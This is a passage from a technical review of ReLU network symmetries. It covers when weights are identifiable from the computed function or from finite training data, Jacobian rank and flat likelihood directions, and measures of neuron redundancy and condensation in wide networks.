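Both sides fall from 1 to 0 between x = 0 and x = 1. The inner weights have opposite signs, so rescaling cannot turn one formula into the other. The remaining cases, with v or e equal to zero, are not identifiable either. For ramps, though, the ambiguity is only between two separate solutions, and the functional dimension is still 6 − 2 = 4, as expected. Grillo and Montúfar also conjecture that every architecture has some weights whose ambiguity is finite in this sense.

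### A complete set of rewriting rules

The results so far compare weights within one architecture and mostly assume that the weights are generic. Zhang and Bölcskei (February 2026) ask a broader question: which changes turn a ReLU network into any other network that computes the same function, even one with different depth and widths? Their answer uses Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement's truth value can be any number from 0 to 1. "Not x" has the value 1 − x, and "x or y" has the value min(1, x + y). ReLU can express both, since

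min(1, x + y) = 1 − σ(1 − x − y).

A network with integer weights and outputs between 0 and 1 therefore corresponds to a logical formula, with the network's inputs as the truth values of its variables. In the 1950s C. C. Chang proved that if two formulas have the same truth value for every choice of inputs, a finite chain of steps using the logic's axioms turns one into the other. Zhang and Bölcskei extend this to networks, showing that, apart from some degenerate cases, two networks compute the same function on the unit cube exactly when such a chain connects their formulas. With additional rules for scaling, the theorem extends to real weights and to any bounded box of inputs.

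The axioms include some familiar symmetries. Swapping x and y in "x or y" corresponds to permuting neurons. The associative law, that "x or (y or z)" equals "(x or y) or z", corresponds to

1 − σ(σ(1 − y − z) − x) = 1 − σ(σ(1 − x − y) − z).

Since x and z are nonnegative, the identity σ(σ(u) − c) = σ(u − c) reduces both sides to 1 − σ(1 − x − y − z). The associative law therefore holds for these truth values because of the same identity that produces hidden kinks. Zhang and Bölcskei classify this law as a *deep symmetry*, which no sequence of changes within single layers can reproduce.

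The theorem completes the list of rules, but it does not give the size of the fiber for particular weights. A chain of steps can pass through formulas that do not correspond to any network, so it need not trace a path through weight space. Explicitly describing the fibers of deep networks, including their dimensions and separate pieces, remains an open problem.

### How common hidden symmetries are at random weights

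An open set can be tiny, so the existence of identifiable weights does not tell us how often they occur. For two hidden layers, the sign test gives an answer. Gegenfurtner and colleagues measure the share of a ball around zero in weight space that consists of identifiable weights. For hidden widths M₁ and M₂, with M₁ at least two and no greater than the number of inputs, they show that this share lies between

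1 − M₂2^(−M₁) − M₁2^(−M₁M₂) and (1 − 2^(−(M₁+1)))^M₂.

For hidden widths 4 and 4 and at least four inputs, the share is between about 0.75 and 0.88. For widths 10 and 10 and at least ten inputs, it is between about 0.990 and 0.995.

We can compute the exact share by counting sign patterns, which are all equally likely. Each second-layer neuron has M₁ + 1 signs, and they all agree with probability 2^(−M₁). The probability that this happens for none of the M₂ neurons is (1 − 2^(−M₁))^M₂. The share is this probability minus the probability of a hidden kink, which is M₁2^(−M₂(M₁+1)).

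| Hidden widths | Identifiable share | Share with a hidden kink |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 53% | 3% |
| 4 and 4 | 77% | 0.0004% |
| 4 and 16 | 36% | practically zero |
| 10 and 10 | 99% | practically zero |

In all but the smallest networks, nearly all the non-identifiable weights have a neuron that is always on or always off. Hidden kinks prove that depth creates new symmetries, but they almost never occur with random weights. The table also shows that the two widths have opposite effects. Each additional first-layer neuron makes it less likely that all of a second-layer neuron's signs agree, while each additional second-layer neuron is another one whose signs might all agree. The shares are the same for Gaussian weights and biases centered at zero, since only the signs matter.

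For deeper networks there is no such formula, and the evidence comes from experiments. Grigsby and colleagues drew 5,000 random parameter settings for each of several architectures with one output, using a standard Gaussian initialization with small random biases. In the main experiment, all hidden layers were as wide as the input. For each setting, they computed the rank of J on random inputs and checked whether it reached its maximum, which is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. They used 100 times as many inputs as this maximum. For example, a network with three hidden layers of width 5 had 95 parameters (with no output bias), so the maximum rank was 80 and each test used 8,000 inputs.

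| Hidden layers | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

The percentages are the shares of weight settings that reached the maximum. Reaching it rules out any continuous family of equivalent weights through that setting other than rescaling, though not separate solutions elsewhere. Falling short is weaker evidence, because random inputs can miss a small region where some weight matters. But the share changed very little when the researchers varied the number of inputs around the value they used, so missed regions probably don't explain much of the shortfall.

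Identifiable weights become much rarer as depth increases. By the sign count, 85% of random weights are identifiable in a network with five inputs and two hidden layers of width 5. With a third hidden layer, only 25% of the settings even reached full dimension. One reason is that the sign test relies on the first layer's outputs taking every combination of nonnegative values. Later layers' outputs cover less of that range, so a neuron with mixed signs can also be always on or always off. Grigsby and colleagues suggest a related reason, that individual neurons' activity varies more between random networks as depth increases.

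The effect of width depends on whether the input dimension grows too. When input and hidden widths grew together, a larger share of settings reached full dimension. Grigsby and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of the kinks, which are more likely to cross in higher dimensions. When they kept the input at five dimensions and widened only the hidden layers, the share fell slightly, so redundancy did not become rarer. These shares were measured at initialization, and training can change them.

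In architectures where many parameter settings reached full dimension, the ranks of the others clustered at intervals of about one hidden width. Neurons in the last hidden layer that are always off could explain this spacing. When the network has a single output, each of these neurons has only one outgoing weight, so switching it off lowers the rank by the width plus one. Grigsby and colleagues doubted that always-off neurons were the cause because they expected each one to lower the rank by about twice the width, counting both incoming and outgoing weights. That is true in the middle of the network, but not in the last hidden layer when there is a single output.

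## Which flat directions exist only because the training data are finite?

A network with one output produces only n outputs on n training inputs. Any change of weights that preserves these outputs leaves the likelihood exactly unchanged, even if it changes the output at other inputs. Such flat directions exist even where knowing the whole function would be enough to identify the weights, and more data can remove them.

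### Relations that hold only at the training inputs

If the rank of the activation matrix is below M, some linear combination of the neurons' outputs is zero at every training input, and the outgoing weights can shift by any multiple of its coefficients without changing a training output. Such a combination must exist when there are more neurons than training inputs (M > n). An output bias acts like an extra column of ones, so with a bias M = n is enough.

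Kobialka and colleagues call a layer overparametrized when its activation matrix on the training inputs has rank below its width, and they look for near-linear dependence among the layer's activations in posterior samples. The definition also applies to layers inside a deep network. If the rank is 3 below the width and the next layer has 20 neurons, there are 3 × 20 = 60 exactly flat directions, because each neuron in the next layer has its own incoming weights.

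Relations can also appear when there are far more inputs than neurons. Suppose every training input is at least 1. On these inputs σ(x), σ(x − 1) and σ(x + 1) equal x, x − 1 and x + 1, so

σ(x + 1) = 2σ(x) − σ(x − 1),

however many inputs there are. At x = 0, though, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. A relation that held everywhere would need neurons that share a kink, and these three have different kinks. In general, a neuron that is on at every training input behaves there like a linear function plus a constant. With p inputs such functions span only p + 1 dimensions, so any p + 2 neurons that are always on satisfy a relation on the training data.

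A neuron that is off at every training input leaves even more freedom. Take the two-neuron network for 6σ(x) again, with w₁a₁ = 6 and w₂ negative, and suppose that all training inputs are positive. The second neuron outputs zero on all of them, so a₂ can take any value. The weights (w₁, a₁, w₂, a₂) = (1, 6, −1, 0) and (1, 6, −1, 50) fit the data equally well, but at x = −1 the first network outputs 0 and the second outputs 50. This freedom in a₂ depends on where the training inputs lie, so adding more positive inputs would not remove it, but adding a single input at −1 with target 0 would force a₂ to be zero. The incoming weight w₂ would still be free, because the neuron would no longer contribute to the output.

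The activation matrix describes changes to the outgoing weights only. Incoming weights can have data-dependent freedom of their own. With training inputs −1, 1 and 2, the network

σ(x − s) + σ(x + s)

outputs 0, 2 and 4 for every s between −1 and 1, just as 2σ(x) does. At x = 0 it outputs |s|. The two columns of the activation matrix are linearly independent unless s = 0, so no change of the outgoing weights alone would be flat. But the two kinks can slide in opposite directions through the gap between the training inputs −1 and 1. When s passes 1, a kink crosses the input −1 and the output there changes.

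### Counting with the Jacobian

The Jacobian J has one column for each of the d weights. With one output, it has one row for each of the n training inputs, so its kernel has at least d − n dimensions. With q outputs, each input contributes q rows, and the bound becomes d − qn. Repeated inputs give J identical rows, so they count only once.

One dataset that Kobialka and colleagues use, on concrete strength, has 1,030 rows and 8 input features. Their usual 70% training split contains 721 rows. A one-hidden-layer network with 8 inputs and M hidden neurons has 10M + 1 weights, so the kernel has at least 10M − 720 dimensions. Rescaling accounts for one direction per active neuron, so at most M of them.

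| Hidden width | Weights | Rescaling directions (at most) | Kernel dimensions forced by 721 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 501 | 50 | 0 |
| 80 | 801 | 80 | 80 |
| 81 | 811 | 81 | 90 |
| 100 | 1,001 | 100 | 280 |
| 200 | 2,001 | 200 | 1,280 |

The two counts overlap because the rescaling directions lie in the same kernel. They are equal at width 80, and the data bound is larger at greater widths. At width 100, at least 180 of the 280 directions cannot come from rescaling. If J would reach its maximum rank of 901 at these weights given enough inputs, these extra directions exist only because there are too few data. Each new input removes at most one of them, so removing them all takes at least 180 more inputs.

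The default network in Kobialka and colleagues' experiments on tabular data is smaller, with three hidden layers of 16 neurons and one output. Including biases, it has 705 weights, fewer than the 721 rows, so the number of rows alone does not guarantee any flat directions. The 48 rescaling directions remain, and any others must come from redundant neurons or from the position of the inputs.

At width 100, the count shows only that the 280 directions are flat to first order, and these directions generally change incoming weights as well as outgoing ones. The activation matrix gives a stronger guarantee, that some changes to the outgoing weights alone are exactly flat, but only from width 721 on.

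### When a kernel direction continues into an exact curve

Suppose J has rank n. A small step in a kernel direction changes the training outputs only at second order, and because J has rank n, a further small change of the weights can correct any resulting errors in the n outputs. The implicit function theorem then implies that the weights near the current ones with the same training outputs form a smooth manifold of dimension d − n, whose tangent space is the kernel. Every kernel direction is therefore tangent to a curve of weights along which the training outputs stay exactly constant.

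Without full rank this can fail. Take training inputs 1 and 2, both with target 0, and a network without an output bias that consists of two copies of σ(x), each with outgoing weight zero. Raising the first neuron's bias to t changes nothing, because the neuron is idle. Changing the outgoing weights to t and −t changes nothing either, because the copies cancel. But if we do both, the network outputs

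tσ(x + t) − tσ(x) = t²

at both training inputs. The combined direction is flat to first order only. A curved path with the same starting direction does no better. At second order, the only available correction is to change the sum of the outgoing weights, which adds a multiple of (1, 2) to the two outputs, and this cannot cancel (t², t²).

Now change the targets to 6 and 12 and add a third neuron that computes 6σ(x). J then has rank 2, and the third neuron's bias can absorb the error:

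tσ(x + t) − tσ(x) + 6σ(x − t²/6)

equals 6 at x = 1 and 12 at x = 2 for every t between 0 and 2. The same direction has become the start of an exact curve of solutions. It is a curve for these two inputs only, since at x = 0 the network outputs t² instead of 0.

Full rank is sufficient but not necessary, because the constant rank theorem only requires J to have the same rank r at all nearby weights. The weights with the same training outputs then form a manifold of dimension d − r, again with the kernel of J as tangent space. The two idle copies violate this condition, because the rank rises from 1 to 2 when either outgoing weight becomes nonzero.

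*The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) proves that, for smooth activation functions, distinct training inputs and d larger than n, the weights that fit the data exactly form a smooth manifold of dimension d − n for almost all targets, unless there are none. By Sard's theorem, the set of target vectors for which J has less than full rank at some exact fit has zero volume, so an arbitrarily small change to the targets avoids it. For all other targets, the matrix of second derivatives of the squared loss has n positive eigenvalues and d − n zeros at every exact fit. For example, a smooth network with 1,001 weights and 721 training rows has 721 positive eigenvalues and 280 zeros.

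The theorem does not apply directly to ReLU, which is not smooth at zero. But as long as no training input crosses a kink, the network's outputs are polynomials in its weights, so the argument works within each such region of weight space. With noisy targets, we should therefore expect exact fits to have full rank, except where a training input lies exactly on a kink. Exact fits to targets produced by a small network need not have full rank. For example, with training inputs 1 and 2 and no biases, the two-neuron networks that fit 6σ(x) form a set of dimension 3, although four weights and two targets would suggest 4 − 2 = 2. The dimension is higher because every such network gives outputs in the ratio 1 to 2. If the second target changes from 12 to 12.1, no exact fit remains.

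Cooper also shows that exact fits exist if the last hidden layer has at least n neurons. For one hidden layer, the construction projects the training inputs onto a line on which they stay distinct, and gives all neurons the same incoming weights but different biases, so that one kink lies just before each projected input. Each neuron is off at all inputs before its kink, so the activation matrix is triangular with a nonzero diagonal, and the outgoing weights can be chosen to fit any targets. This existence result doesn't need a smooth activation function, so it covers ReLU. A follow-up, *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), says that most real networks are narrower than this and conjectures that exact fits appear at much smaller widths.

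A more direct result for ReLU networks also covers imperfect fits. The *activation pattern* of a network on a dataset is the record of which hidden neurons are on for each input. *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2024) proves that, outside a set of volume zero, the weight space consists of finitely many open sets, on each of which the activation pattern and the rank of J are constant. The constant rank theorem therefore applies on each set, so at almost all weights, every direction in the kernel of J is tangent to a curve of weights with exactly the same training outputs.

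The exceptional set has little volume, but it matters because it can include weights with several idle neurons, like the two idle copies, and redundant solutions often contain such neurons.

Even where an exact curve exists, a straight step along the kernel usually leaves that curve. Halving the step gives a simple numerical check. If the change in the training outputs falls to about a quarter, the straight line is flat only to first order. If the change is zero at both step sizes, the line is exactly flat at least that far. The check does not show whether a curved path would preserve the outputs. Some approximations treat the whole kernel as flat, such as the Gaussian one in which the posterior variance along the kernel equals the prior variance. They are reliable only for steps small enough that the second-order change stays below the noise in the data.

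### How the rank varies between weights

Grigsby and colleagues call the rank of J on a given set of inputs the *batch functional dimension*. It is the number of independent ways small weight changes can alter the outputs on those inputs, so it measures complexity at particular weights. Permutation and rescaling do not change it.

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues illustrate how it varies with a single hidden neuron, aσ(wx + b) + c, and training inputs 0, 1 and 2. For nonzero a, the rank depends only on where the neuron is on:

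| Neuron is on at | Rank of J | Kernel dimension | What can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| no input | 1 | 3 | w, b and a separately |
| only 0, or only 2 | 2 | 2 | scale, and the slope around that input |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 | scale |
| all three | 2 | 2 | scale, and a constant that b and c share |

The rank is highest when the neuron is on at two of the training inputs and off at the third. When it is on at all three, the data determine a straight line but not where the kink is. Raising b by t and lowering c by a·t then leaves the three outputs unchanged until the kink reaches one of the inputs.

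The rank of J also limits each gradient step taken on the full training set. The gradient of the loss is a combination of the rows of J, so the step is perpendicular to the kernel and lies in a subspace whose dimension is the rank of J. In the 1,001-weight network for the concrete data, that subspace has at most 721 dimensions. Grigsby and colleagues point out that the subspace changes as the weights change, so the path of the weights over many steps can leave it.

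They also show that the batch functional dimension equals the rank of JJᵀ, the *neural tangent kernel* on the batch. This matrix contains the inner products between the gradients at different inputs. For smooth activation functions, an earlier theorem guarantees under further conditions that gradient descent finds an exact fit near its starting point if the matrix has no zero eigenvalue. They leave open whether something similar holds for ReLU, where the rank can jump as an input crosses a kink.

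### When a finite sample determines the weights

In 2022, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues defined weights as *locally identifiable* from a set of inputs if all sufficiently close weights that give the same outputs on those inputs are positive rescalings of them. Their analysis replaces the weights with *path products*, the products of the weights along each path from an input or a bias to an output. In the one-neuron example, the path products are wa, ba and c. As long as the activation pattern stays fixed, the network's outputs on the training inputs are linear in these products.

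The training outputs restrict the path products to the solutions of some linear equations. The products that actual weights can produce form a manifold, usually curved, whose dimension is the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons. The weights are locally identifiable exactly when the current products are the only nearby point where these two sets meet. If the neuron in the example is on at 1 and 2 but off at 0, the outputs are c, wa + ba + c and 2wa + ba + c, which determine all three products. If it is on at all three inputs, the outputs determine only wa and the sum ba + c, so a line of solutions remains.

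Comparing ranks is easier than intersecting manifolds. The weights are locally identifiable if the rank of J equals the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons, provided that no training input lies on a kink and every hidden neuron has at least one nonzero incoming weight and one nonzero outgoing weight. With n training rows and q outputs, J has qn rows, so qn must be at least that difference. The single-output network with 1,001 weights and 100 hidden neurons therefore needs at least 901 training rows to meet this condition, and 721 are too few.

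Bona-Pellissier and colleagues also give a necessary condition, but it requires the rank of a matrix with one column per path, and they left open how to compute that rank efficiently. A network with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 30 neurons has 25,720 weights and about 21 million paths. The constant-rank result from 2024 avoids this computation at almost all weights. There, if the rank of J is below its maximum, the solutions have more dimensions than rescaling can provide, so the rank of J alone determines whether rescaling accounts for all nearby solutions. A distant solution may still fit the same data.

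This test interests anyone trying to copy a network's weights from its outputs, who wants to know whether the queries so far are enough. It also interests a provider who wants to keep the weights secret and would like to show that those queries are not enough.

In the 2024 paper, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues prove that J can reach its greatest rank at the given weights with no more inputs than that rank, if the inputs are well chosen. Random sampling may take more, because it can miss some of the regions on which the network is linear. Let ρ be the probability that a random input lands in the least likely region, and n* the size of the smallest set that reaches the greatest rank. If n is at least 2n*/ρ, then n random inputs fall short of that rank with probability at most 4/(nρ). For n* = 901 and ρ = 1/1,000, about 1.8 million inputs give a failure probability of at most about 0.2%. The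 bound is conservative, and it assumes a distribution that covers the whole input space, which real data rarely do.

### Ranks measured on handwritten digits

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues measured these ranks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained networks with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of equal width and 10 outputs on 6,000 images. One backward pass per output and image gives one row of J. A standard linear algebra routine then finds the rank, which takes longer than computing the rows. At width 30, J has 60,000 rows and 25,720 columns.

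The researchers compared ranks on the training images, 20,000 test images, and 20,000 or 40,000 images of Gaussian noise. On the noise images, trained networks nearly always reached the greatest possible rank, so their weights were locally identifiable from noise. On the digits, the ranks stayed below the maximum. A shortage of rows cannot explain this at width 30, where there were 60,000 rows and the greatest possible rank was 25,630. Up to width 25, the ranks on the training and test images were nearly equal, which suggests that more digits would not have helped. Identifying the weights would take inputs that do not look like digits, just as doing so for the two-neuron network for 6σ(x) took a negative input.

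Part of the gap comes from pixels that are zero in every image, such as those in the corners of MNIST images, which are always black. Each such pixel gives J a column of zeros for every first-layer neuron, so at width 30 it lowers the attainable rank by 30. When the researchers added Gaussian noise to the training images, the rank on those images rose and came close to the maximum at the highest noise level, which fits this explanation.

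But the black pixels don't change during training, so they cannot explain why the rank falls. In a run of 3,000 epochs at width 30, the rank on the training images fell steadily, even though the network classified all of them correctly from epoch 120 on. The rank on the test images fell more slowly, and even on noise images it fell from 25,630 to 24,769.

Wider networks showed a larger gap. The researchers increased the width from 1 to 85, raising the number of weights from 809 to 82,205. Above width 25, the rank on the training images fell below the rank on the test images, and both grew more and more slowly while the maximum kept rising almost in proportion to the number of weights. Networks of width 12 or more classified every training image correctly, but the test error kept falling, from 10.1% at width 12 to 5.8% at width 85.

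Random labels had a weaker effect. At width 30, replacing up to 4,500 of the 6,000 labels with random ones raised the test error from 8% to 73%, but the rank on the training images rose with the first 500 random labels and then stayed roughly stable. The rank increased more clearly at widths 50 and 60.

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues explain the low ranks by the shape of the set of outputs that a network can produce on the training inputs. They suggest that the low-rank parts of this set lie on its outer edge, so if the targets lie outside the set, the closest attainable outputs tend to be on a low-rank part. They call this *geometry-induced implicit regularization*. They illustrate the idea with a schematic drawing but do not prove it, and they say that a formal link between rank and generalization is still missing. The measurements also have a weakness, because a computed rank treats singular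 values below some cutoff as zero and can therefore fall when training makes the outputs much less sensitive to a direction without making it flat.

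## Do trained networks become more redundant as they get wider?

By most measures, trained networks become more redundant as they get wider. Their neurons are hardly ever exact copies of one another, so researchers have to measure approximate redundancy. Some of these measures also rise with width in untrained networks, which makes it hard to tell how much of the increase comes from training.

### A test on posterior samples

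Kobialka and colleagues tested one-hidden-layer ReLU networks of different sizes. They drew a long chain of weight settings from each network's posterior and searched every setting for neurons where shifting outgoing weight from one to another had little effect on the network's outputs on the training data.

They first group similar neurons. They leave out neurons whose output is constant on the training inputs and standardize every other neuron's activation column to mean 0 and variance 1. Two neurons are linked if the cosine similarity of their standardized columns, which equals the correlation between their activations, exceeds a threshold. A cluster is a set of neurons connected by links, either directly or through other neurons.

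For each cluster they then compute a number S. Let H consist of the activation matrix's columns for the cluster's k neurons. S is the smallest length that the vector Hv can have under two conditions:

S = min |Hv|, where v₁ + … + v_k = 0 and v₁² + … + v_k² = 1.

Here v is a change in the outgoing weights, and Hv is the resulting change in the training outputs. Because the entries of v sum to zero, v moves weight between neurons without changing the total. H contains the original activations, not the standardized ones, so S measures the actual change in output. If two neurons have the same column h, then v = (1, −1)/√2 gives Hv = 0, so S is zero.

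As the networks grew, small values of S became more common, until nearly every posterior sample contained such redundancies. Kobialka and colleagues conclude that likelihood-flat directions are more common in larger networks.

### How flat a small S is

Only S = 0 means exactly flat, and only on the training data. If the outgoing weights move a distance t along v, the training outputs change by a vector of length tS. For a network that fits the data exactly, with Gaussian noise of variance s², the log-likelihood then falls by

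t²S² / 2s².

With S = 0.1 and s = 1, a step of length 1 lowers the log-likelihood by a negligible 0.005. A step of length 10 lowers it by 0.5, and a step of length 100 by 50. If the noise is ten times smaller, a step of length 1 lowers it by 0.5. So the same value of S can correspond to a nearly flat direction in one problem and a noticeably curved one in another.

The main text and the appendix also describe the condition slightly differently. In the main text, S = 0 means that some zero-sum combination of activations is *constant* across the training inputs, while the appendix formula given above requires the combination to be *zero*. Suppose two neurons output (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 4) on three inputs. Their difference is −1 on every input, so they are redundant by the main text's description, but the formula gives S = √1.5 ≈ 1.22. The main text's version is right for networks with an output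 bias, which can absorb the constant and make the direction exactly flat. Without an output bias, the constant changes the predictions, so the formula is right.

### Why S falls with width anyway

Adding a neuron to a cluster can never raise S, because S is a minimum over reweightings and every earlier reweighting is still available with a zero for the new neuron. If wider networks have larger clusters, part of the downward trend in S comes from how S is defined.

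The effect can be abrupt. Take two copies whose activation columns are h and 2h. One of them is clearly redundant, but the only zero-sum reweighting is (1, −1)/√2, up to sign, so S is |h|/√2, about 71% of the length of h. Adding a third copy with column 3h makes S exactly zero, because

1·h − 2·2h + 1·3h = 0

and the coefficients 1, −2 and 1 sum to zero. In general, a reweighting of k copies has to satisfy two linear equations, one for the sum of its entries and one for the output. Three copies always leave a solution, while two leave one only if their columns are equal. A count of zeros can therefore jump when clusters grow from two neurons to three, although the pair was just as redundant.

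S also depends on where the neurons lie on their rescaling curves. Halving the incoming weights of the neuron with column 2h and doubling its outgoing weight leaves the function unchanged but makes the two columns equal, so S drops from 0.71|h| to zero. S also shrinks when all activations in a cluster shrink. If a wider network replaces one neuron with 100 near-copies that contribute equally, with incoming and outgoing weights scaled down by the same factor, each copy's activations are a tenth as large as the original's, and S falls tenfold from this change of scale alone.

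Even a layer with no copies at all shows the trend. Let M neurons compute σ(x), σ(x − 1/M), σ(x − 2/M) and so on, with kinks evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and spread 1,000 training inputs evenly over the same interval. Neighboring neurons are strongly correlated, so they all end up in one cluster. Give three neighbors the weights 1, −2 and 1, divided by √6 to make the length 1. Their combined output is a small tent of height 1/(M√6) and base 2/M, and zero everywhere else. S is therefore at most about

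√1000 / (3M^1.5),

which is 0.33 for ten neurons and 0.011 for a hundred. Ten times the width makes this bound about 32 times smaller, although every neuron has its own kink and nobody has trained anything.

Large clusters are also easy to obtain, because a weak correlation is enough to link two neurons when there are many training inputs. Kobialka and colleagues set the threshold at the correlation needed to reject the hypothesis that activation columns are independent, with a Bonferroni correction. A layer of M neurons has M(M − 1)/2 pairs, and the correction divides the acceptable error rate by that number so that unrelated neurons rarely get linked by chance. With the 721 training rows of the concrete dataset and an overall error rate of 5%, a correlation of about 0.13 would be enough at width 16, and about 0.16 at width 100.

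For standard normal inputs and neurons without biases, a correlation of 0.16 corresponds to incoming weights about 78° apart. With five input features, roughly a third of randomly oriented pairs are less than 78° apart, so 100 random neurons would almost certainly form a single cluster. S would then describe the whole layer. Once a cluster has at least two more neurons than there are training inputs, S must be zero.

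The measured trend may still be real, and posterior samples of wide networks may well contain many near-copies. To establish this, one would have to compute the same statistic for random weights at each width and show that the posterior samples have lower values. Scaling every column to length 1 and dropping the zero-sum condition would also help, since the pair h and 2h would then count as redundant without a third copy.

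### What S leaves out

Whenever the formula gives S = 0, the reweighting v is in the kernel of J, but much of the kernel never shows up in S. The analysis is therefore not equivalent to examining the kernel at each sample, although Kobialka and colleagues describe it that way.

S does not detect every flat direction, because v changes only outgoing weights. Every active neuron has a flat rescaling direction that also changes its incoming weights, so a network with 50 active neurons has at least 50 exactly flat directions even if S is large in every cluster. S also does not detect a kink that can slide between two training inputs, as in σ(x − s) + σ(x + s).

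The test also misses relations between neurons in different clusters. For example, σ(x) − σ(−x) − σ(x − 1) + σ(1 − x) = 1 for every x. On inputs spread evenly around ½, σ(x) and σ(x − 1) rise together while σ(−x) and σ(1 − x) fall, so the method puts the first pair in one cluster and the second pair in another. Neither pair is redundant by itself, and both get a positive S.

The rank of J covers all these cases but takes much more computation. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues found that in networks trained on handwritten digits, this rank grew more slowly than the number of weights as the layers widened. This agrees with the trend in S.

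### A target with a known number of neurons

Redundancy is easier to recognize if we know how many neurons the target needs. Rügamer generated data from a network with five inputs and five hidden neurons, added noise of variance 1, and sampled from the posteriors of networks with 5, 10, 20 and 40 neurons. The datasets had 64 to 16,384 examples. Each chain started from weights that an ordinary optimizer had already fitted.

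The theory predicts that surplus neurons become copies of the five true ones. If k copies together replace one true neuron, each copy's share of that neuron's contribution should follow a Beta(3, 3(k − 1)) distribution. With two copies, a share should average ½ with a standard deviation of 0.19. With eight copies, the average number per true neuron at width 40, it should average ⅛ with a standard deviation of 0.07.

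To check this, Rügamer assigned every sampled neuron to the true neuron whose incoming weights had the most similar direction. The measured shares closely followed the predicted distributions for groups of 2 to 14 neurons. The average size of a sampled neuron's weights in the direction of the true neuron's weights also matched the theory, and the match improved with more data.

This is better evidence of duplication than S provides, because it tests how much each neuron contributes, and the prediction has no adjustable parameters. However, every neuron gets assigned to some true neuron, however poor the match, and the moment test measures only the component of its weights along the true neuron's weights. A neuron 60° away would count as if its weights were half as long. The result is therefore consistent with exact copies, but also with neurons scattered around the true direction whose deviations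 largely cancel in the output.

The setup also favors redundancy. By construction, five neurons are enough to represent the target, so every exact solution at width 40 has 35 surplus neurons. Real data have no such preset number, and a wider network might use its extra neurons to fit finer detail.

### Redundant neurons in image classifiers

In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) looked for redundancy in networks trained by gradient descent. They trained several standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small color images, and on the much larger ImageNet. They also trained small networks with one hidden layer on synthetic data. For most architectures, they multiplied the width of every layer by factors from ¼ to 4, so the small networks had between 32 and 512 hidden neurons. Test accuracy did not fall as the networks widened.

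They distinguish two kinds of neuron that a network could do without. *Prunable* neurons can be deleted with little effect on the predictions, without adjusting the other weights. *Redundant* neurons have activations that are approximately linear combinations of other neurons' activations, so deleting them may require adjusting the remaining neurons' outgoing weights.

A neuron can be redundant but not prunable, or vice versa. Two copies of σ(x) with outgoing weights 103 and −97 compute 6σ(x), so one of them is redundant. But deleting the second without adjusting the first changes the slope from 6 to 103. Conversely, a neuron with outgoing weight zero is prunable even if it has its own kink, so that no combination of other neurons reproduces its activations.

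To measure redundancy, Casper and colleagues applied principal component analysis to each layer's activations on test data, which finds the combinations of neurons that account for most of the variance. If a layer of 128 neurons needs 50 components to explain 95% of the variance, it counts as having 78 redundant neurons. To measure prunability, they deleted random neurons until the predicted label had changed on 20% of the test examples.

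The *gain* is the average factor by which the number of redundant or prunable neurons grows when the width doubles. A gain above 2 means the number grows faster than the width. The gain was above 2 for both kinds of neuron in all but two cases: redundant neurons in Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, and prunable neurons in one CIFAR-10 classifier trained on random labels.

Several variations help to narrow down the cause:

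- Networks that memorized random labels also became more redundant with width, so redundancy does not require a simple target and does not by itself imply good generalization.
- Weight decay, data augmentation and dropout, a method that randomly switches off neurons during training, had only modest effects on the trends.
- The variance of the initial weights mattered more. AlexNets, a type of image classifier, that differed only in initialization traded one kind of surplus for the other, with more prunable neurons in some and more redundant ones in others.
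- There was no consistent relation between a layer's depth and its share of surplus neurons.

Most of the new neurons can be useful even when the gain is above 2. Suppose 10 of 100 neurons are redundant, and after doubling the width 30 of 200 are. The gain is 3, but 80 of the 100 added neurons are not redundant. Casper and colleagues make the same point, and in their networks the number of non-redundant neurons also grew with width, but more slowly than the number of redundant ones.

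As with S, the result needs a comparison with random weights. Casper and colleagues calculate that both counts grow in proportion to the width in a randomly initialized network, which would give a gain of exactly 2. That cannot hold for redundancy when the inputs have few dimensions. For example, if the inputs have ten standard normal features and a wide layer has randomly oriented neurons without biases, linear functions of the inputs account for about 73% of the variance in the activations and quadratic functions for most of the rest. About 60 components are therefore enough for 95% of the variance, however wide the layer is. Roughly 200 neurons then count as redundant at width 256 and roughly 450 at width 512, so the gain is above 2 without any training.

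One of the synthetic datasets had ten features, so its gain above 2 may partly reflect this effect. The gains on that kind of data were also smaller than in the other experiments. The effect is weaker for images because they have far more dimensions, but even there the number of components can't exceed the number of test examples.

In 2022, Diego Doimo and colleagues reported that neurons in the last hidden layer of wide image classifiers split into groups that carried the same information and differed only by independent noise. They saw this redundancy only when training was regularized and reached zero training error.

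### How training can pull neurons together

A ReLU network that starts from very small weights has a simple reason to develop near-copies. Its outputs are close to zero at first, so the error on each training example is about equal to the target yᵢ. For a neuron without a bias, gradient flow on half the sum of squared errors then gives

dw/dt = a·g, where g is the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the training inputs at which the neuron is on.

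The vector g depends on the data and on where the neuron is on, but not on any other neuron. As long as this activation pattern stays the same, w moves only along g. If a is positive, the part of w along g grows while the part perpendicular to g stays fixed, so w turns toward g as it gets longer. When its length has grown by a factor r, the sine of the angle between w and g has shrunk by the same factor. For a neuron that starts 60° away from g:

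| Growth in the length of w | Final angle to g |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 52° |
| 2 times | 26° |
| 10 times | 5° |
| 1,000 times | 0.05° |

All neurons with the same activation pattern and a positive outgoing weight turn toward the same g. If their weights start small and have to grow a thousandfold to fit the data, the neurons end up almost parallel. This gathering of many neurons onto a few directions is called *condensation*.

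Suppose a network is trained on two inputs, (1, 0) with target 3 and (0, 1) with target 4. Neurons that are off at both inputs do not move. Among the rest, a neuron with a positive outgoing weight turns toward (3, 4) if it is on at both inputs, toward (1, 0) if it is on only at the first, and toward (0, 1) if it is on only at the second. Neurons with negative outgoing weights shrink or switch off, because both targets are positive. A layer of 10,000 neurons therefore gathers around the same three directions as a layer of 10, with about a thousand times as many neurons near each. The group near (3, 4) grows fastest and can fit both targets by itself.

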